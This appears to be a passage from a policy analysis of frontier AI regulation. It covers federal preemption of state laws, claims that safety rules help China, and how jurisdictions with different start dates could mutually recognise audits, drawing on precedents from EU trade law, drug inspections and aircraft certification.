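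A better argument for federal rules is that the states lack the capacity to enforce complicated ones. Bullock points out that the Commerce Department has decades of experience writing detailed regulations, while California cannot make a developer replace a vague framework with a useful one. He says xAI's framework, for example, complies with SB 53 but describes the company's practices only in general terms. He would accept losing the state frontier laws if robust federal versions of the same duties replaced them.

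Critics of preemption reply that the federal government can build capacity without limiting what states can require. Fiefia calls states "laboratories of democracy" whose experiments give Congress examples to build on, although he accepts that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Butler wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and leave courts to resolve direct conflicts. The July bill's reporting deadline, adopted from New York's and Illinois's laws, is an example of what Congress can learn from states.

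One difficulty with a federal floor is that the state laws reach developers everywhere, so the strictest large state can in effect set some duties for the whole country, including for people who cannot vote there. This matters little while the duties are to publish and report, but it would matter much more if a state began to decide which models developers could release. A federal ceiling on licensing alone would therefore be easier to justify than one on transparency.

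### Does regulation give ground to China?

The claim that safety rules help China comes mainly from the Trump administration and from companies that want lighter rules. CSIS describes the administration's AI policy as an effort to win a global race, particularly against China, by removing obstacles such as regulation. In Executive Order 14365, the administration likewise argues that American companies must be free of cumbersome regulation to win, and that excessive state regulation stands in the way.

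This is at least an attempt to weaken rules because of a rival. But Chinese developers already face security assessments and filings for many public services, and since September 2025 they have had to label AI-generated content. Unlike American developers, they do not have to publish a framework for catastrophic risk. Still, California requires no approval before release, so repealing SB 53 would not remove an approval delay that Chinese companies avoid.

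The administration's decisions also suggest that it does not always treat China's progress as the overriding concern. In December 2025, the month of the executive order, it agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China. Supporters argue that such sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. Even so, hundreds of thousands of advanced chips would probably do more to help Chinese developers catch up than publishing a few frameworks would do to slow American ones.

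Rivalry with China can also lead to stricter rules. On 12 June 2026 the US government used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. According to Bullock, this in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. No state frontier law has a comparable effect. The government acted without a law designed for the purpose and gave Anthropic no lead time.

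In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI, and Washington announced a channel for discussing AI incidents. The announcements set no common safety duties or start dates, but they show that the two governments can treat some AI risks as a shared problem while they compete. A government can warn the other only about incidents it knows of, so American reporting duties would make such a channel more useful.

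## Can mutual recognition work between different schedules?

Under mutual recognition, each jurisdiction accepts compliance or testing done under the other's regime, so a developer doesn't have to pay for the same safety audit twice. Jurisdictions with different start dates can safely accept evidence from each other, such as audit reports. Accepting compliance with the other jurisdiction's rules is much riskier, because if those rules haven't taken effect yet, a developer can comply without doing anything.

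### Recognising rules, results or auditors

If Illinois recognised another jurisdiction's rules, a developer that followed those rules would not have to follow Illinois's. If it recognised test results, the developer would still have to meet Illinois's rules but could use tests done elsewhere to prove it. If it recognised auditors, a firm approved by another government could audit the developer against Illinois's rules.

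Illinois doesn't need an agreement to use foreign auditors, because any firm that meets the act's conditions can do the work.

Mutual recognition binds both sides, whereas equivalence is one jurisdiction's decision to accept another's regime as good enough, and it can withdraw that decision. The EU let its equivalence decision for Swiss stock exchanges lapse at the end of June 2019 because talks on a wider treaty with Switzerland had stalled, not because the exchanges had become less safe. The ability to withdraw equivalence quickly is useful for a safety rule, but it also gives the jurisdiction that holds it something to bargain with.

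### A French liqueur and woodworking machines

German law once required fruit liqueurs to contain at least 25% alcohol, which kept out Cassis de Dijon, a French blackcurrant liqueur with 15% to 20%. Germany argued that weak liqueurs would get people used to drinking. In 1979 the European Court of Justice rejected this, noting that shops already sold many weak drinks and that people often dilute strong ones. Since then, a product lawfully made and sold in one member state can generally be sold in the others, even if it does not meet their rules.

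Under an exception to mutual recognition, a country can still enforce its own rule if it needs the rule to protect safety, health or another important public interest and nothing less restrictive would work. In a 1986 case, France required woodworking machines to protect workers from their own mistakes, while Germany relied more on training them. The Court let France keep its rule because the European Commission had not shown that machines from other countries protected users equally well.

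The Cassis principle would be a poor model for frontier AI duties. A product can be lawful in its home country because that country has no rule, so a developer based in a place without an audit duty could sell everywhere without an audit unless each importing government successfully invoked the exception. The EU can accept this partly because it has a common court, and because it has replaced national rules with common ones for many dangerous products, such as medicines and cars. Illinois and the EU have no common court or legislature.

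### Drug factories: 21 years to full recognition

American and European inspectors used to visit many of the same medicine factories. A 1998 agreement was supposed to let each side rely on the other's inspections after a three-year transition, but this part never took full effect. It would have required the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to assess the inspectorate of every EU member state.

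The US and the EU started again in 2014, with FDA staff observing the EU's audits of its national inspectorates. A revised agreement began to operate in November 2017, when the FDA had recognised eight of the 28 inspectorates. It recognised the last, Slovakia's, in July 2019.

Recognition began at different times for different countries. The FDA could rely on French inspections while it was still assessing Slovakia, so the slowest inspectorate didn't delay the others or lower the standard for them. The US and the EU each kept their own manufacturing rules and the right to inspect any factory themselves. In August 2017 the FDA agreed to share confidential inspection material, including trade secrets, with EU regulators so that they could see the reasons behind a conclusion.

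Even the second attempt took five years. If training computation kept doubling every six months, it would grow about a thousandfold in that time. But the FDA had to assess 28 inspectorates, while Illinois and one partner would each have to assess only one agency. They could learn a lot by observing one audit together.

### Aircraft after the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new American aircraft. Under an agreement in force since 2011, EASA, its European counterpart, validates the FAA's certificate without repeating all the work. EASA focuses on new features and on points where European rules differ. The FAA does the same for European aircraft.

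The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, and EASA validated it the same month. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development, and an international review found that the FAA had not been adequately informed. The FAA had also delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, so EASA, by relying on the FAA, was indirectly relying on Boeing.

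EASA suspended Boeing 737 MAX flights on 12 March 2019, a day before the FAA did. It then ran its own review and test flights, and cleared the aircraft in January 2021, ten weeks after the FAA and with some conditions of its own. The US-EU aviation safety agreement stayed in force, but EASA relied less on the FAA's work afterwards, and its director, Patrick Ky, said it would review American projects more independently. Congress also tightened the FAA's control over the work it delegates to manufacturers.

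A frontier AI audit could involve a similar chain. The developer writes the framework, chooses the auditor and supplies much of the information. A second government that accepted the audit report without seeing the evidence would have less direct knowledge of the model than EASA had of MCAS.

### How the slower date takes over

Suppose jurisdiction A requires audits from 2028 and jurisdiction B from 2030, and A treats anyone who complies with B's law as complying with its own. A developer that chooses B's regime can then satisfy A's law without an audit until 2030. If B later postpones its duty to 2032, that developer also gains two more years in A, without a vote in A's legislature.

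A recognition clause also undoes the main advantage of a market-access rule, because a developer that sells in A can choose B's rules without moving. If A accepts B's rules only from companies based in B, developers have a reason to move there, and B has a reason to keep its start date late. This can create the conditions for a race to the bottom that did not exist before.

Jurisdictions that refuse to recognize any of each other's audits waste the time of auditors, who are already scarce. If four jurisdictions each required a separate annual audit of ten developers, auditors would have to do 40 audits a year. If the jurisdictions all accepted one report per developer, auditors would do ten, plus some extra work where the laws differ.

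Regulators that rely on the same audit report also share its mistakes. If each audit had a 20% chance of missing a serious flaw, two independent audits would both miss it only 4% of the time. Regulators should therefore use some of the time they save to check what the first auditor did not test, as EASA now does more often.

### What the state laws recognise

California, New York and Illinois each let a developer comply with a federal standard instead of some state requirements. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three provisions together as a safe harbour, but the Illinois provision covers much more than the other two.

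The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose standards for incident reporting are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has nearly the same clause. In both states, a federal standard can replace only the duty to report incidents.

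| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a federal standard can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Potentially any duty in the act |
| Must the federal standard require audits? | No | No | Yes, at least substantially equivalent to the state's |
| Does the state get copies of federal incident reports? | Not necessarily | Yes, at the same time | Not necessarily |
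| If the standard stops qualifying | State must revoke its approval | State must revoke its approval | State must update its guidance |
| Can another state's or country's law qualify? | No | No | No |

Illinois allows a federal standard to stand in for the whole act, so it sets more conditions. The standard must manage catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the act and require independent audits of risk assessments and incident reporting. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) interprets the clause as covering only the corresponding duties. Under that interpretation, a federal law without whistleblower protection would leave Illinois's protection in place.

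A developer must first declare that it intends to rely on the federal standard. It then counts as compliant only to the extent that it meets that standard, and failing to meet it violates state law. The state can therefore act even if the federal government has not started enforcing its rule or the standard is only guidance.

None of the three laws requires a federal standard to be in effect before the state designates it. Suppose Congress passed a 72-hour reporting rule in 2027 that took effect in 2028. If a state designated the rule immediately, a developer might argue that it could comply in 2027 by reporting nothing. The state could reasonably reply that its law requires equivalent standards, but it could avoid the argument by having the designation take effect when the federal rule does.

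New York's requirement for copies also matters for public reporting. California's annual public summary covers only incidents that its Office of Emergency Services has reviewed. If developers switched to federal reporting and sent California no copies, the state could have little left to summarise.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a separate bill from the one the state enacted, would recognise far more. If developers had published a safety protocol and a report on the model, it would shield them from liability for critical harms, such as 100 deaths, that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly. A developer with a similar protocol could instead qualify for this shield by agreeing to follow the EU code or by letting a federal agency test its models. Following another state's "substantially similar" framework would also count as complying with the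 whole act.

That bill does not require the other state to enforce its framework, and gives Illinois no power to suspend recognition. It would also stop applying once the federal government enacted overlapping requirements, even if those requirements took effect years later.

### What the EU accepts

Developers of general-purpose models cannot comply with the EU's AI Act by following another country's law. The closest provision, in the European Commission's *Article 39*, allows testing organisations from a country that has an agreement with the EU to do the work of notified bodies if they meet the EU's requirements or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. A recital quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 39* supports mutual recognition of assessment results and links it to the EU's commitments under world trade rules.

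But Article 39 belongs to the chapter on high-risk systems, and the duties on general-purpose models do not involve notified bodies. A developer that has not signed the code of practice could still submit tests or an audit report prepared for Illinois as evidence that it complies with the EU's duties. The Commission would judge that evidence against those duties, so a later start date in Illinois would not delay them.

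Evidence produced under an American state law would probably cover only part of what the EU requires. CSIS finds that the EU regime covers more models, risks and kinds of harm than any of the state laws. For example, an Illinois audit might not cover large-scale manipulation. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would be above the EU's threshold but below Illinois's, so there might be no Illinois audit to submit.

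Differences in scope are common elsewhere too. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that almost all the jurisdictions address the same four functions in similar terms but diverge in nearly everything else. Of the 17 that define the models they regulate, only the EU and South Korea use a quantitative threshold. The other 15 rely on a written description or on the type of content a model produces. Two governments could therefore impose nearly identical duties and still disagree about which developers have to meet them.

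### Certifying whole jurisdictions

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a more ambitious arrangement in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). A new International AI Organization would certify that a country's regulation of civilian AI met international standards. It would assess governments, which would still regulate their own developers. Countries could ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and stop exporting specialised chips and other inputs to those jurisdictions. The organisation could require countries to impose both restrictions as a condition of certification.

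Aviation already has a similar system, in which the FAA assesses whether other countries' aviation authorities meet international standards. In May 2021 it downgraded Mexico. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones until the FAA restored the rating in September 2023. A partial penalty like this is easier to impose than a complete ban, because it does not strand passengers.

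Jurisdictional certification would give slow countries a reason to catch up, much as the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions did. Governments would also not have to negotiate with every partner separately. Twenty jurisdictions form 190 possible pairs, but a central organisation would need to make only 20 assessments.

The import ban would be hard to enforce. Customs officers can identify a refrigerator that contains CFCs, but a car looks the same whether or not its designers used an uncertified model, and eventually most goods may involve AI somewhere in production. Restrictions on chips are more practical because chips have few suppliers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adopts that part of the idea and would deny advanced chips to countries without certified regulation. Either plan would still need the United States and China to accept outside judgement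 of their laws, or other countries to act against them.

Certification also needs a rule about dates. If the organisation certified countries when they adopted a law, a country could enjoy the benefits for years before its developers had to comply. A provisional certificate could address this by giving limited access to chips or markets until a fixed date, and lapsing if the duty had not begun by then.

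### An audit in 2028 and another in 2029

Illinois requires its first audits in 2028. Suppose a second jurisdiction, B, requires them from 2029, and both want to avoid duplicate work. Illinois would have to amend its act before it could accept B's audits in place of its own, because the act recognises only federal standards. But an auditor can already use reliable test results from B as evidence.

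| Year | What Illinois should accept from B | What B should accept from Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | No audit to replace; agree on what audits should cover | The same |
| 2028 | Relevant test results, but not compliance with B's law | Illinois's reports, for information |
| 2029 | Test results; B's audits only as evidence while Illinois observes how B enforces the duty | A recent Illinois audit, for the parts the laws share |
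| 2030 onwards | B's audit for the shared parts, if B enforced the duty in 2029 | The same as in 2029 |

In 2028 the Illinois auditor might use tests B's government had run on the same version of a model. The auditor would need the underlying data as well as the score, and would still have to judge whether the developer had followed Illinois's rules. B has no audit duty yet, so nothing in its law could replace the Illinois audit.

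In 2029, B can rely on Illinois audits from the first day because Illinois has already completed a round of them. Suppose the auditor delivered its Illinois report in September 2028 and the developer released a new model in March 2029. B could accept the findings on internal controls, but it should require new audit work on the new model and on any duty that Illinois does not impose.

Suppose each audit takes 1,000 auditor-days, with 700 spent on questions common to both laws and 300 on questions specific to one. The table compares separate audits with two kinds of recognition. Under shared evidence, one team does the common work in 2029 and writes a report for each jurisdiction.

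| Auditor-days | 2028 | 2029 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate audits | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Shared evidence | 1,000 | 1,300 | 2,300 |
| Illinois accepts compliance with B's law | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Only 700 of the 2,000 days that the last option appears to save come from avoiding duplication. Another 1,000 come from skipping the 2028 audit, and 300 from dropping the questions that only Illinois asks. A legislature that counted all 2,000 as reduced bureaucracy would be treating the loss of that audit and those questions as a benefit, when it is a loss of oversight.

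The example suggests the following terms for a recognition clause:

1. The other jurisdiction's duty must already apply to the same developer and model, and an authority must be able to penalise a breach and be willing to do so. Recognition ends automatically if that jurisdiction postpones the duty or stops enforcing it.
2. Recognition covers only the questions that both laws ask. The developer must separately meet any stricter requirement.
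3. Each regulator receives the full audit report and can question the auditor.
4. Each regulator can suspend recognition of a model, an auditor or the whole regime without the other's consent. It must publish its reasons, and the developer must retain a domestic auditor within 90 days.

The third condition would require changes to current law. The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill lets state officials see the audit report only with the redactions the developer is permitted to make, so Illinois may have no full copy to share. Incident reports are also hard to share abroad. California and Illinois list their legislatures, governors, the federal government and appropriate state agencies as possible recipients, but not foreign regulators. New York's wording, "other governmental entities", is broad enough to include them. The simplest solution is to require the developer to send the full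 report to every regulator that relies on it, under confidentiality rules like those the FDA and the EU agreed on.

A regulator also needs the power to suspend recognition because it may learn of a problem before its partner does, or take it more seriously. If Illinois found in 2030 that an auditor had accepted a developer's claims without checking them, it could stop accepting that auditor's reports but still recognise B's other audits. The developer would have the 90 days to find a replacement, and incident reporting and its own framework would still apply during that time.

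Recognition on these terms would also reduce what developers gain from a delay in B. If audits were separate, postponing B's duty would save a developer 1,000 auditor-days a year. With shared evidence, the developer would still have to do the common work for Illinois, so the postponement would save only 300.
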